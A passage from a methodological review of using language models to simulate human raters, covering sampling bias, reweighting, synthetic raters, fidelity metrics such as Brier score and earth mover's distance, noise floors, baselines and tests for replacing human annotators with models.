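The first column of percentages applies to CrowdLLM's 1% sample, which contained about two people. The table also understates the problem, because one member isn't enough to represent a group. A simulator fitted to one member's ratings couldn't separate that person's taste from the group's. With 30 raters and a group that makes up 10% of the population, there is an 18% chance of getting at most one member. In the Korean pilot, even about 11 conservatives were probably too few.

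### A pool that differs from the population

The calculations so far assume that the researcher picks raters at random from the population she wants to describe. If she recruits mostly one kind of person, her results will also be biased, and a larger sample won't fix that.

Suppose half of the population calls 30% of tweets offensive and the other half calls 60% offensive, so the true average is 45%. If 80% of the people on a recruitment platform belong to the more tolerant half, a sample from the platform will average about 36%. Recruiting 10,000 people instead of 100 makes the estimate more precise, but it will still be close to 36%. The same pool can distort a test of whether a simulator can replace a rater, because a simulator that matches the more tolerant half will tend to pass.

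### Raters the model knows and raters it doesn't

A developer with few raters might hope a model will learn from them how age or education affects ratings, then apply this to new people. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five existing datasets with US raters. The last column of the table applies the design effect with c = 0.1.

| What people rated | Items | Raters | Ratings | Held-out raters in the test | Independent ratings |
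|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy of tweets | 1,993 | 261 | 12,516 | 53 | 2,200 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 1,500 | 262 | 13,036 | 53 | 2,200 |
| Politeness of emails | 3,718 | 506 | 25,042 | 102 | 4,300 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 350 | 123 | 43,050 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 14,071 | 1,481 | 60,654 | 297 | 12,100 |

The safety dataset has more than three times as many ratings as the offensiveness dataset, but it is less useful for estimating an overall average because each rater supplied 350 ratings. The safety row follows the paper's training and test splits. Elsewhere, the paper gives a count of 104 raters, which excludes careless ones.

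The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, to predict the rating that a particular person gave to a particular text. They compared four kinds of input:

- The text alone.
- The text and the rater's age, gender, race and education.
- The text and an identifier, such as "unique identifier 42".
- The text, the demographics and the identifier.

They ran each version 30 times and tested it in two ways. In one test, the texts were new but the raters had supplied some of the training data. In the other, the model had seen none of the test raters' ratings. The table shows the results relative to a model that received only the text.

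| Added to the text | Gain for known raters | Gain for held-out raters |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | Small, on all five tasks | Almost none |
| Identifier | Much larger | Almost none |
| Both | About the same as the identifier alone | Almost none |

An identifier can't help with a new rater, since the model has never seen that number before. The failure of demographics is more informative, because a model that had learned how older people judge politeness, for example, should have predicted better for older people it hadn't seen.

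Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model was using demographics to identify individuals. In the offensiveness data, 17 raters were white women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one was an Asian man in his fifties with a graduate degree. His demographic description works like an identifier, so the model can learn his habits from his training ratings and apply them whenever that description appears. It can't learn each of the 17 women's habits this way, because they all share the same description.

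To check this, the researchers compared raters who had a unique combination of attributes with raters who had one of the most common combinations. Demographics helped most for the unique raters and gave no consistent or substantial gain for the others. This supports their explanation but doesn't quite prove it. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that people with rare profiles may have had experiences that affect their ratings more strongly. The data can't rule this out, because a unique rater has no counterpart on whom to test the model.

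Raters' demographics may also be only weakly related to their ratings on these tasks. Orlikowski and colleagues cite work on several language datasets, including three of theirs, in which rater characteristics explained less than 10% of the variance in ratings. (The share c in the design effect can be larger, since it includes every consistent difference between people, not only demographic ones.) A shortage of raters probably isn't the whole explanation, because the sentiment model trained on ratings from 1,036 people and gained almost nothing either. However, the ten most common profiles in that dataset all describe people aged 50 or over, so the model had little chance to learn how younger adults differ.

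These results weaken the case for CrowdLLM, which relies on demographic profiles. Lin and colleagues appear to have used the same offensiveness ratings, although their profiles also included occupation.

Past results do not all agree. Orlikowski and colleagues mention a 2023 study in which demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, while identifiers made them worse. In Sorensen and colleagues' comparison, demographics did help with new raters on political survey questions.

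The models with identifiers also came closest to the real distribution of ratings on texts that divided people. So data from a few hundred raters can be enough to simulate how those same people would disagree about new texts, but the results don't show whether this extends to the wider population.

### Reweighting the raters

If a pool contains too few people from some group, a researcher can give their ratings more weight. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, adapt this standard survey technique to training data. Each rating gets the weight

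group's share of the population / group's share of the raters.

Suppose half the population is type A and half is type B, but six of a tweet's nine raters are type A and three are type B. The weights are 0.5/0.667 = 0.75 for A and 0.5/0.333 = 1.5 for B. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so the method makes one extra copy of each type B rating. The model then trains on 12 ratings, six from each type.

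The researchers tested this on 3,000 tweets with real judgments of offensive language and hate speech, using 12 ratings per tweet. The two rater types were artificial. Type A was 5 to 30 percentage points less likely than the real raters to call a tweet offensive, and type B was more likely by the same amount. The researchers then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, on balanced, unbalanced and reweighted versions of the data.

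For offensive language, the models trained on unbalanced data gave probabilities further from the real share of raters who called a tweet offensive, and this error grew as the types of rater differed more. Reweighting reduced it to about the level achieved with balanced data. Accuracy at choosing between "offensive" and "not offensive" fell in every version as the types grew further apart, but it differed little between versions, so a developer who compared only accuracy would have missed the problem. For hate speech, which was much rarer, reweighting brought no clear improvement on the full set of tweets, though it seemed to help on the most contested ones.

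This experiment is close to a best case because the researchers knew exactly which type each rating came from, and the types differed by design in how they rated. In practice, a developer needs to know:

- which characteristics affect the ratings,
- the population share of each group defined by those characteristics, and
- which group each rater belongs to.

Demographics are often the only rater characteristics available, and *Beyond Demographics* suggests that they account for little of the disagreement between raters on many tasks. Weighting by age and gender won't correct a pool that is unusual mainly because its members spend so much time online.

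Copying ratings doesn't add information. Twelve ratings, three of them duplicates, carry only about as much information as eight independent ones, fewer than the nine that people gave, because chance variation in the type B ratings counts double. The method reduces bias but loses some precision. If a group has no raters, its share of the raters is zero and no weight can be calculated for it.

### Adding synthetic raters

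When real members of a group are missing, a developer can ask a language model to play them. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) first tested how well persona prompting does this without fitting. The table gives the average error in predicting single ratings for Llama 3.3 70B, the best of four models overall, and for a rule that always guesses the dataset's average rating.

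| What people rated | Raters | Error, always guessing the average | Error, persona prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 262 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Politeness of emails | 506 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (1 to 3) | 123 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Doctors' communication with patients | 589 | 0.87 | 1.02 |
| Toxicity of online comments | 17,172 | 1.05 | 0.93 |

On two of the five tasks, the synthetic ratings were less accurate than guessing the average human rating every time, though the paper describes them as moderately aligned with human ratings. Guessing the median would be a stronger baseline, because the median minimizes absolute error.

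Next, Xu and colleagues added synthetic ratings to the training data of their own model. The model combines the text with the rater's identity and demographics, then passes the result through two or three of several small subnetworks, which can specialize in different groups. The researchers tried four ways of choosing the synthetic raters and three ways of using their ratings in training. Some combinations improved predictions of offensiveness and safety ratings. The synthetic ratings helped little with politeness and not at all with the doctors' communication, where a person's own experience of health care probably matters a lot.

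The improvements may not have come from representing more perspectives, because randomly chosen synthetic raters helped more than those selected for diverse profiles and rating habits. The extra data may instead have reduced overfitting. With 12 combinations per dataset, a few could also beat the original model by chance.

The experiment also provides little evidence about new raters, because 85% to 92% of raters appeared in both the training and test data on every dataset except toxicity, where 40% did. A fair test of synthetic raters would remove a real group from the training data, replace it with synthetic members, and measure the error on the real members.

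As with simulated survey answers, adding more synthetic raters doesn't reduce the model's bias. If the model misjudges what older women find offensive, it will make the same mistake for every older woman it simulates. One of the training methods gives less weight to synthetic ratings from groups that the model simulates badly, but the method needs real ratings from those groups to estimate the weights.

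### Recruiting more people

The most direct remedy is to recruit more people and ask each for fewer ratings. With c = 0.1, 1,000 ratings are worth 92 independent ratings if ten people give 100 each, but 714 if 200 people give five each. The larger group of raters is also very unlikely to miss a group that makes up 5% or 10% of the population.

New people cost more than extra ratings, because each has to pass a screening and read the instructions. If recruiting someone costs as much as C ratings, the most efficient number of ratings per person is

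m = √(C(1 − c)/c).

With C = 10 and c = 0.1, this is about nine. The next table compares three ways to spend a budget equal to the price of 1,000 ratings.

| Ratings per person | People | Ratings | Independent ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 900 | 83 |
| 9 | 52 | 468 | 260 |
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The middle plan buys about half as many ratings as the first but is three times as useful. Asking each person for only one rating wastes most of the budget on recruitment.

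This advice is for estimating what a population thinks. Simulating particular people requires the opposite, because the model needs enough ratings from each person to learn their habits. In the experiments with identifiers, the training data contained roughly 30 to 35 ratings per person on four of the five tasks, and LLM-RUBRIC had about 31 questionnaires per rater.

Recruiting more raters doesn't help if they all come from the same unrepresentative pool. A researcher can instead set quotas or spend more of the budget on groups that the simulator predicts badly. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) take the second approach in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*. They treat differences between groups' ratings as something to estimate, not as errors around one correct label.

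### When a model knows a group's average better than its members

There is a serious argument that a language model can sometimes do better than a few human raters. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models and people estimate the share of a group that would find a comment toxic.

The researchers used 120 online comments. About 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people, all in the US, had said whether they personally found each comment toxic. The researchers treated the share of each group that said yes as the correct answer. A separate set of people then estimated these shares for their own gender or another, and the models estimated them too.

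One estimate from a GPT model was more accurate than one person's estimate for all three groups, even when that person belonged to the group. People tended to underestimate how many others would find a comment toxic. Averaging several people's estimates helped at first, but the improvement leveled off because people shared some misconceptions. For women, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own judgments.

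The last result is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose 60% of women find a comment toxic. One woman's answer, used as an estimate of that share, is either 100% or 0%, and its expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Averaging k women's answers reduces this to 0.24/k. With four women it is 0.06, equivalent to missing by about 24 points, so a model that misses by that much on this comment is as accurate as the average of four women's answers.

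Many datasets have only three to five raters per item. If a group makes up 10% of the population, there is a 59% chance that five randomly chosen raters will include nobody from it. In that case, a rough estimate of the group's view is better than none. Amin and colleagues conclude that models have the advantage when the group is broad, human ratings are scarce, or the available raters don't belong to the group.

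The advantage shrinks for smaller and more specific groups, which small samples tend to miss. On chatbot conversations that over 100 people had rated for safety, all 16 models tested became less accurate as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women, then to college-educated Black or Latino women. But several models estimated the views of young men without a college education more accurately than those of young people in general.

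A model can also have low error without capturing how a group's ratings differ from others', because giving nearly the same estimate for everyone works well whenever groups mostly agree. Amin and colleagues therefore tested whether estimates reflected which comments men and non-binary people judged differently. Non-binary and male raters' estimates for their own groups correlated at 0.31 with the real differences. Three of the tested models had correlations of only 0.05 to 0.08, significantly worse than the human estimates, although one GPT model did about as well as people.

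Prompting a model to reason before answering sometimes made its estimates worse. One comment included the phrase "MEN ARE TRASH", and 89% of non-binary raters found it toxic. Qwen3-32B estimated 42%, after reasoning that the comment was aimed at men, not non-binary people. Models differed enough to change whether they did better or worse than people, so a developer needs real ratings from the group to find out whether a given model is good enough.

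All of these results concern averages. If a woman disagrees with most other women, her rating counts as an inaccurate measurement of what women think on average. A simulator of raters should still reproduce it, because for that purpose her rating is correct by definition.

A model can estimate group averages well but predict individual ratings poorly. Suppose 60% of women and 50% of men find a comment toxic, and a model estimates both shares perfectly. In a population with equal numbers of each, gender explains only 1% of the variance in individual ratings, so accurate group averages are compatible with the finding that demographics hardly help to predict a new person's ratings.

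For a yes-or-no question, the group's average at least gives its label distribution, but on a five-point scale, an average of 3 could mean that everyone chose 3 or that half chose 1 and half chose 5.

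## How is a fitted simulator's fidelity measured?

A simulator can predict group averages accurately without predicting individual ratings accurately, so no single score can establish its fidelity. A score's meaning depends on which ratings the developer held out from fitting, which measure they used, and how well a perfect simulator would do on the same ratings.

### New items, new raters or both

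Suppose four people each rate the same four tweets, and a developer picks four of the 16 ratings at random for testing:

| | Tweet 1 | Tweet 2 | Tweet 3 | Tweet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | fit | **test** | fit | fit |
| Ben | fit | fit | fit | **test** |
| Cara | **test** | fit | fit | fit |
| Dan | fit | fit | **test** | fit |

Before the simulator predicts Ana's rating of tweet 2, the developer fits it to her ratings of the other three tweets and to everyone else's ratings of tweet 2. The same goes for the other test ratings. A good score here shows only that the simulator can predict missing ratings for people and tweets that were already in the data it was fitted to.

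The same leakage occurs in larger datasets. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) uses a dataset in which each sentence has five ratings and each rater judged 20 sentences. If a developer fitted a simulator to a random 80% of these ratings, the training set would include about three ratings of the same sentence as a typical test rating, and about 15 ratings by the same rater.

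Leaked ratings of an item can make other raters' ratings of it much easier to predict. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measured this effect on IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations in which several raters labeled the emotion of each line. Revealing one other rater's label multiplied the typical probability given to a held-out rater's label by about 1.8, and revealing a second multiplied it by another 1.25. These forecasts used only the revealed labels, so a simulator that also receives the item would probably gain less.

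To avoid both leaks, the developer can divide the people and the tweets separately:

| | Tweets 1 and 2 | Tweets 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | used for fitting | tests new items |
| Cara and Dan | tests new raters | tests both at once |

The top right block tests how well the simulator predicts her current raters' views on future tweets. The bottom left tests how well it predicts a different population's ratings of tweets she already has. The bottom right is the strictest test, with new people rating new tweets, but it uses data inefficiently. Holding out 20% of the raters and 20% of the items leaves 64% of the ratings for fitting and only 4% for this test.

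Many researchers use a less strict test. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) tests on new raters but allows the same posts to appear in both the fitting and test data. Orlikowski and colleagues also allowed this overlap in the test where demographics hardly improved predictions for held-out raters, so unfamiliar texts can't explain that result.

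*The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) includes a stricter test, with new people judging new images. The researchers estimated a few personal weights from some of each new person's judgments, then predicted that person's held-out judgments. They varied the number of judgments used for estimation but kept the held-out set the same. A developer who claims that ten ratings are enough to simulate a new person needs a test like this.

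Two other leaks are easy to miss. First, the same text can appear as two separate items, for example when someone reposts a tweet. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) handles the same problem in software that categorizes purchases by keeping all records with the same description on one side of the split. Second, the base model's training data may already include a public dataset and its ratings. Splitting the dataset doesn't fix this, but testing on ratings collected after the model's training ended does.

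### Measures of fidelity

Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the shares of people who give each rating, and q₁, q₂ and so on the simulator's shares. The squared distance, which is the Brier score used earlier, is

Σ(pₖ − qₖ)².

It ignores the order of the ratings. If everyone gives a comment 1 out of 5, a simulator that always outputs 2 and one that always outputs 5 both have a squared distance of 2. The earth mover's distance takes order into account. It is

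Σ|Pₖ − Qₖ|,

where Pₖ and Qₖ are the shares of ratings at or below k. The same two simulators get 1 and 4, the number of scale points each rating would have to move. This is the distance in scale points that several earlier tables reported.

Neither measure depends on who gave which rating. To test whether the simulator matches individual raters, the developer compares each person's real and simulated ratings, using the correlation between them and the average absolute error. In the next table, Ana, Ben, Cara and Dan gave the same comment ratings of 1, 2, 4 and 5.

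| Simulator | Simulated ratings, in the same order | Squared distance | Earth mover's distance | Correlation | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 4, 1, 5, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cautious | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Constant | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1.25 | 1.5 | undefined | 1.5 |

The shuffled simulator reproduces the distribution perfectly, but its individual predictions are worse than guessing 3 for everyone. The cautious simulator moves every rating one point toward the middle, which distorts the distribution but keeps people in nearly the right order. Correlation alone can also be misleading, because a simulator that added two points to every rating would still have a correlation of 1.

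Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, found similar failures in practice. They gave 31 language models the profiles of 30 Lithuanian employees and asked each model 20 times how far each person would agree with "I don't like changes", on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-5.4 mini answered 2 in 552 of 560 completed attempts. Its average of 1.99 was close to the employees' real average of 2.07, but its answers barely differed between employees. Gemini 3 Flash's answers varied slightly more than the employees' did, but their correlation with the employees' real answers was −0.10. The model relied almost entirely on how relevant each employee had said recent changes at work were to them, which was only weakly related to the real answers.

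Relations between variables need another measure. Suppose people's ratings correlate at 0.3 with age, 0.1 with education and −0.2 with time spent online, while the simulated ratings correlate at 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4. The simulator gets the directions right but makes every relation twice as strong. The ordinary correlation between the two lists is a perfect 1. The concordance coefficient penalizes the exaggeration:

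2s_xy / (s_x² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)²).

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the two lists, s_x² and s_y² are their variances, and s_xy is their covariance. For these two lists, the result is 0.78.

### The noise floor

Suppose exactly half of all potential raters find a tweet offensive, and the simulator outputs 50%. Five raters can't split evenly, so the comparison will show an error even though the simulator is perfect. The expected squared distance in such a case is

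(1 − Σpₖ²)/n,

where n is the number of raters. This is the noise floor, and for the evenly split tweet it is 0.5/5 = 0.10. If 90% of people agree about a tweet, the floor is 0.18/5 = 0.036. With 100 raters the two floors would be 0.005 and 0.0018.

A simulator will therefore seem to do worse on contested items even if it predicts them just as well. The expected measured distance is the true distance plus the floor, so the developer can correct for this by subtracting the floor. She doesn't know the true shares, but she can estimate the floor by using the observed shares in the same formula and dividing by n − 1 instead of n. This estimate is right on average. It is 0.12 for a tweet with a three-to-two split, 0.08 for four to one, and 0 for a unanimous one. The estimates are too rough to use for a single tweet, but their average over many tweets is useful.

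The average floor is about 0.057 for Leonardelli and colleagues' collection of tweets. A simulator that scored 0.077 on these tweets would have a true squared distance of 0.02, equivalent to missing each tweet's share by ten percentage points. The 0.069 floor that Bisharat and colleagues reported for cyberbullying ratings has the same cause.

The earth mover's distance has no such simple correction. With few raters, it can also favor simulators that show too little disagreement, as discussed for CrowdLLM. The squared distance doesn't have this problem, because the true shares always give the lowest expected score.

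Using the same ratings to estimate the floor and score the simulator is risky because both results then contain the same chance variation. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this by splitting each item's raters into two groups, one for estimating the best possible score and one for scoring the model. If a model beats the estimated limit by more than the margin of error, the study's rule is to check for a leak, a badly estimated limit or a mismatch in procedure before claiming superhuman performance. Kolluri and colleagues' fine-tuned model scored below its estimated floor, so it deserves the same checks.

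The fidelity score also needs an interval. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) describes a procedure that repeatedly draws a random set of items and then, for each item, a random set of its raters. This accounts for chance in the choice of both items and raters, but it misses most of the design effect because it draws raters separately for each item. A variant for items rated in batches reduces this problem by drawing the same raters for the whole batch.

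### How far people agree with themselves

People don't always repeat their own answers, so no simulator can predict individuals perfectly. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects that adjust for this. One simulated 1,000 people from long interviews, then divided the simulations' accuracy by how accurately the same people repeated their own answers two weeks later. The result was 85% on a general US social survey. The other project simulated 2,058 people and got 88% on economic experiments by a similar method.

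These percentages may overstate a simulator's fidelity. Suppose people repeat 80% of their answers when asked again, and a simulator matches 68% of their answers. The simulator then scores 68/80 = 85%. If always choosing the most common answer matches 60%, that rule scores 60/80 = 75%. A developer should report that rule's score alongside the simulator's.

A simulator can match people's answers more closely than they match their own when asked again. If a woman would say yes to a question 80% of the time, two of her answers would match 68% of the time, but a simulator that always says yes would match 80% of her answers. Correlations work similarly. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė cite a typical value of 0.78 for how consistently people answer such questionnaires on two occasions. If we treat this as the correlation between the two sets of answers, a simulator's highest possible correlation with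 one set is the square root of 0.78, or about 0.88.

A simulator's consistency with itself is not evidence of fidelity. The median model in that study scored 0.87 on the same kind of measure, higher than people do, because it kept giving the same answer whether or not that answer was right for the person being simulated.

### Beating a cheap baseline

The full study by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė covered 263 Lithuanian employees. In March and April 2020 they had answered 68 questions about change in their organizations, engagement with their work and their own performance. The researchers gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees and scored the simulated answers on five components:

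- Distribution (25% of the score) is how closely the shares of each answer match.
- Correlation (25%) is how closely the relations between pairs of questions match.
- Reliability (20%) is whether answers to questions about the same attitude are as consistent with each other as people's are.
- Mediation (20%) is the size of one indirect effect, in which attitudes to change affect engagement, which in turn affects performance.
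- Group differences (10%) covers gaps such as the one between managers and other staff.

The researchers compared the models with a Gaussian copula, a simple statistical method that records how often people choose each answer and how strongly the answers correlate, then generates artificial respondents with the same properties. It doesn't use the wording of the questions. They fitted it to the 163 employees who weren't among the 100.

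| Source of the answers | Total | Distribution | Correlation | Reliability | Mediation | Group differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 100 people | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Copula fitted to 163 others | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Best model, MiniMax-M3 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

The real answers score below 1 because the researchers compared them with all 263 employees, and any 100 people differ from the full group by chance. The best language model only matched the copula, a method with no knowledge of work or attitudes, and the other 36 models scored lower.

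Even this near tie probably overstates how well MiniMax-M3 did. Its perfect mediation score is far above the real people's 0.71, which suggests that this component is noisy and that the best of 37 models was partly lucky. Without mediation, the totals would be about 0.93 for the people, 0.85 for the copula and 0.77 for MiniMax-M3. But the ranking depends on the weights. When the researchers gave more weight to mediation and group differences, the best model led the copula by 0.80 to 0.70.

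The copula had an advantage over the models because it used answers from 163 people, while the models had none. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well a model fine-tuned on those answers would have done. When the researchers added three people's complete answers to the prompts of six models, the average score was almost unchanged (0.66 in both cases), but three people is a very small sample.

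A high total also did not rule out serious problems. Given one real questionnaire and one simulated by MiniMax-M3, a classifier would have picked out the simulated one about 98% of the time. The researchers also used each model's answers to build a formula that predicts performance from attitudes and engagement. A formula built from real answers explained 28% of the variance in performance among other employees. For 20 of the 37 models, including MiniMax-M3, the formulas built from the models' answers did worse than guessing the average.

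A developer with enough human data to fit a simulator can also fit a simple baseline, and there is little reason to use the simulator if it doesn't do better. The right baseline depends on what the developer holds out. For new raters and known items, it could be other people's average rating of the same item. For known raters and new items, it could be the rater's own average. When both are new, it could be the overall distribution of ratings or a simple regression on the words in each text. A copula fitted to human ratings can't produce answers to a question that nobody has answered, so a language model is most likely to be worth using for new questions.

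### From one setting to another

Even when a simulator beats the baseline on new raters and items, the result applies only to the kinds of people and items tested. Hullman and colleagues argue that many researchers claim more than this, showing that a model's answers resemble people's in one setting and then using the model in related settings where they have no human data. For example, some have argued that models can be used to study human trust in general because they play trust games much as people do.

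Drawing on earlier theoretical work, Hullman and colleagues explain that this would require, among other things, that the model's training data contain no scenarios from the population the researcher wants to study. Otherwise the model may do well on familiar scenarios and badly on new ones. Researchers can rarely check this for the best models, because companies rarely publish their training data.

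The other requirement is that the model's errors don't change the quantity being estimated, which can happen even when the errors are small. Suppose conservatives and liberals both donate $10 on average, while the simulated averages are $11 and $9. With equal numbers in each group, the overall average is exactly right, but the comparison shows a $2 difference that doesn't exist. In a regression on a single variable Z, the error in the coefficient is

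Cov(Z, e)/Var(Z),

where e is the simulator's error for each person. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which labels that were 90% accurate put a coefficient off by roughly 30%, and 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

A simulator's errors may be related to different variables in different settings, so testing it in one setting can't rule out such a relationship in another. A researcher could check by collecting human answers in the new setting, but then she would have less need for the simulator.

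The argument proves that resemblance doesn't guarantee accuracy in new settings, but it doesn't prove that simulators usually fail there. A researcher could measure how often they fail, and the method of Huang, Wu and Wang does something like this with a pool of past survey questions. Hullman and colleagues accept a similar exception when a researcher can list all the scenarios of interest in advance, such as every combination of players and payoffs in a game. If she tests a random sample of them on people, the simulator's accuracy on the sample is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the whole list, even if the model has memorized some of the scenarios.

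For drawing conclusions about people, some researchers recommend an approach they call statistical calibration. It includes rectification, which doesn't require an accurate simulator, and methods that use human answers to predict the simulator's error for each kind of case and subtract it. The gains so far are modest. In one study, adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions.

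Most of this evidence comes from surveys and experiments. In *Validating language models as study participants*, a blog post about the paper, Jessica Hullman confirms in reply to a reader that the argument also applies to ratings of texts. She expects larger savings there because researchers who rate texts have usually already tried to reduce disagreement between raters. That is less likely to hold when the researcher wants to simulate the disagreement itself.

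### Simulating only to explore

Some users simulate many possible studies, pick the most promising and run those with real participants. They never draw conclusions about people from the simulated data. Their best reply to Hullman and colleagues is that the human study validates the finding. A bad simulator may waste their time, but it can't put a false finding into their results. Even a biased simulator is useful if it picks better studies than chance would.

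Hullman and colleagues largely accept this but doubt the savings are large. They cite a replication of 156 experiments in which simulations reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, depending on the model, but also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that weren't significant in people. Suppose 10 of 100 possible studies would work, and a simulator has both of those rates. It would flag about 8 of the 10 good studies and 75 of the 90 bad ones, so a flagged study would have about a 10% chance of working, the same as one picked at random.

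Ranking studies by simulated effect size should work better than checking whether the simulated effects are significant. In two large collections of experiments, simulated and human effect sizes correlated at roughly 0.5 and 0.85. The ranking will be least reliable for small effects, which many behavioral studies look for. A researcher should also run a few low-ranked studies with people to check whether the simulator led her to reject good ideas.

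Simulated effect sizes are a poor guide to how many people to recruit. In the Lithuanian survey, 36 of 37 models got the direction of the indirect effect right, but the median simulated effect was 0.42, compared with 0.16 in people. The required sample grows roughly with the inverse square of the effect, so a researcher who planned around 0.42 would recruit only about a seventh of the people needed. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė recommend using a statistical baseline to choose the sample size and consider language models good enough for predicting an effect's direction. They may be overrating the models when the effect might not exist, because the models' combined answers showed a significant effect for four of seven indirect effects that were indistinguishable from zero in the human data.

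Exploration can also mean testing a study's design instead of predicting its result. Hullman suggests asking a language model for artificial data that would challenge the researcher's expectations, with effects that vary widely between people, for example, and running the planned analysis on that data. For this purpose, the data have to be possible but don't have to resemble what real people would do.

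## When may a simulator stand in for a human rater?

Whether a simulator is good enough to use depends on both its fidelity score and how often human raters agree with each other. Matching people's ratings 70% of the time is excellent on a task where people match each other 65% of the time, and poor where they match 95% of the time. Several teams have therefore developed pass-or-fail tests that compare a model with the human raters. People rate a small sample of items, and if the model passes, the researcher uses it to rate the rest.

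Finding no significant difference between a model and human raters isn't enough to show that the model can stand in for them, because a small enough sample will never show one. Suppose a rater agrees with the majority on eight of ten tweets and a model on five. The difference isn't statistically significant, but that is hardly evidence that the model is as good as the rater.

A non-inferiority test starts by assuming that the model is worse than people by more than a chosen margin, and the model passes only if the data make this implausible. An equivalence test starts by assuming that the model differs from people by more than the margin in either direction, so a model can fail by agreeing with people too well. A non-inferiority test suits a researcher who wants one good label per item, while an equivalence test is closer to what a researcher simulating disagreement needs.

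### Leaving one rater out

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a non-inferiority test for groups of at least three raters. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each item, measure how well the model agrees with the remaining raters, and how well the left-out rater does. For labels, the measure is the share of the remaining raters who chose the same label.
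3. Calculate the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the left-out rater, and the share on which the rater did at least as well as the model. Ties count toward both.
4. Subtract a margin from the rater's share. If the model's share is significantly higher than the result, the model beats that rater.
5. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

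The margin accounts for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for expert raters, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.

Suppose Ana, Ben, Cara and a model each label 100 tweets as offensive or not. With three raters and two labels, only two kinds of tweet affect the result. If all three raters agree and the model gives the other label, it loses to each of them. If two raters agree with the model and the third doesn't, the model wins against the third. Every other comparison is a tie.

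| Rater left out | Model agrees better | Rater agrees better | Ties | p-value with a margin of 0.1 | Model beats rater? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 14 | 9 | 77 | 0.001 | Yes |
| Ben | 8 | 9 | 83 | 0.016 | Yes |
| Cara | 3 | 9 | 88 | 0.12 | No |

The model beats two of the three and passes. It counts as beating Ben, who did slightly better, because its deficit of one tweet in 100 is well within the margin.

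The choice of margin largely decides this result. With a margin of 0.05, the model would beat nobody, and with 0.2 it would beat everyone. Similarly, the models that Calderon and colleagues checked on real data passed on almost every dataset with margins above 0.3 and failed on almost every one with margins below 0.05. The researchers accept any margin that someone can reasonably justify, so a researcher who already wants to use the model has wide latitude to choose one that lets it pass. A margin chosen before seeing the results would be more convincing.

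The test was applied to ten datasets, each with between 3 and 50 raters. The tasks included judging restaurant reviews, scoring summaries and describing images of skin lesions. With a plain prompt, 25 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset passed, and at least one of the six models passed on eight datasets. When four rated examples were added to the prompt, at least one model also passed on a ninth dataset, the summaries. No model passed on the tenth, in which three experts compared chatbot conversations.

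The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old, but their results still show how performance can vary within a task. On the skin lesions, every model passed for features involving color but did poorly on those involving shape. A pass on one rating question therefore doesn't show that a model will pass on another question about the same items.

Calderon and colleagues recommend rating 50 to 100 items. In their experiments, models that could pass with a margin of 0.2 mostly did so before 100 items, while passing with a margin of 0.1 took about 100 to 150. Each rater should have rated at least 30 items.

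#### A perfect score without disagreement

For simulating raters, the main problem with the test is that a model can get a perfect score without showing any disagreement between raters. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model gets this score if it always gives the majority label or, for numerical ratings, the average. Such a model is an ideal judge in the sense used at the start.

When one rating dominates, a simulator can also pass the test just by giving that rating most of the time. Three experts rated the summaries for consistency, and their majority score was 5 out of 5 for 89% of them. Mistral, a small model, passed the test on consistency because it also usually answered 5, although its scores for the summaries overall had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. A model that always answered 5 would pass too. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items with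 rare labels, which should be standard whenever one label dominates.

### Swapping the model into the group

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, proposed an equivalence test. It uses Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement between raters:

α = 1 − D_o/D_e,

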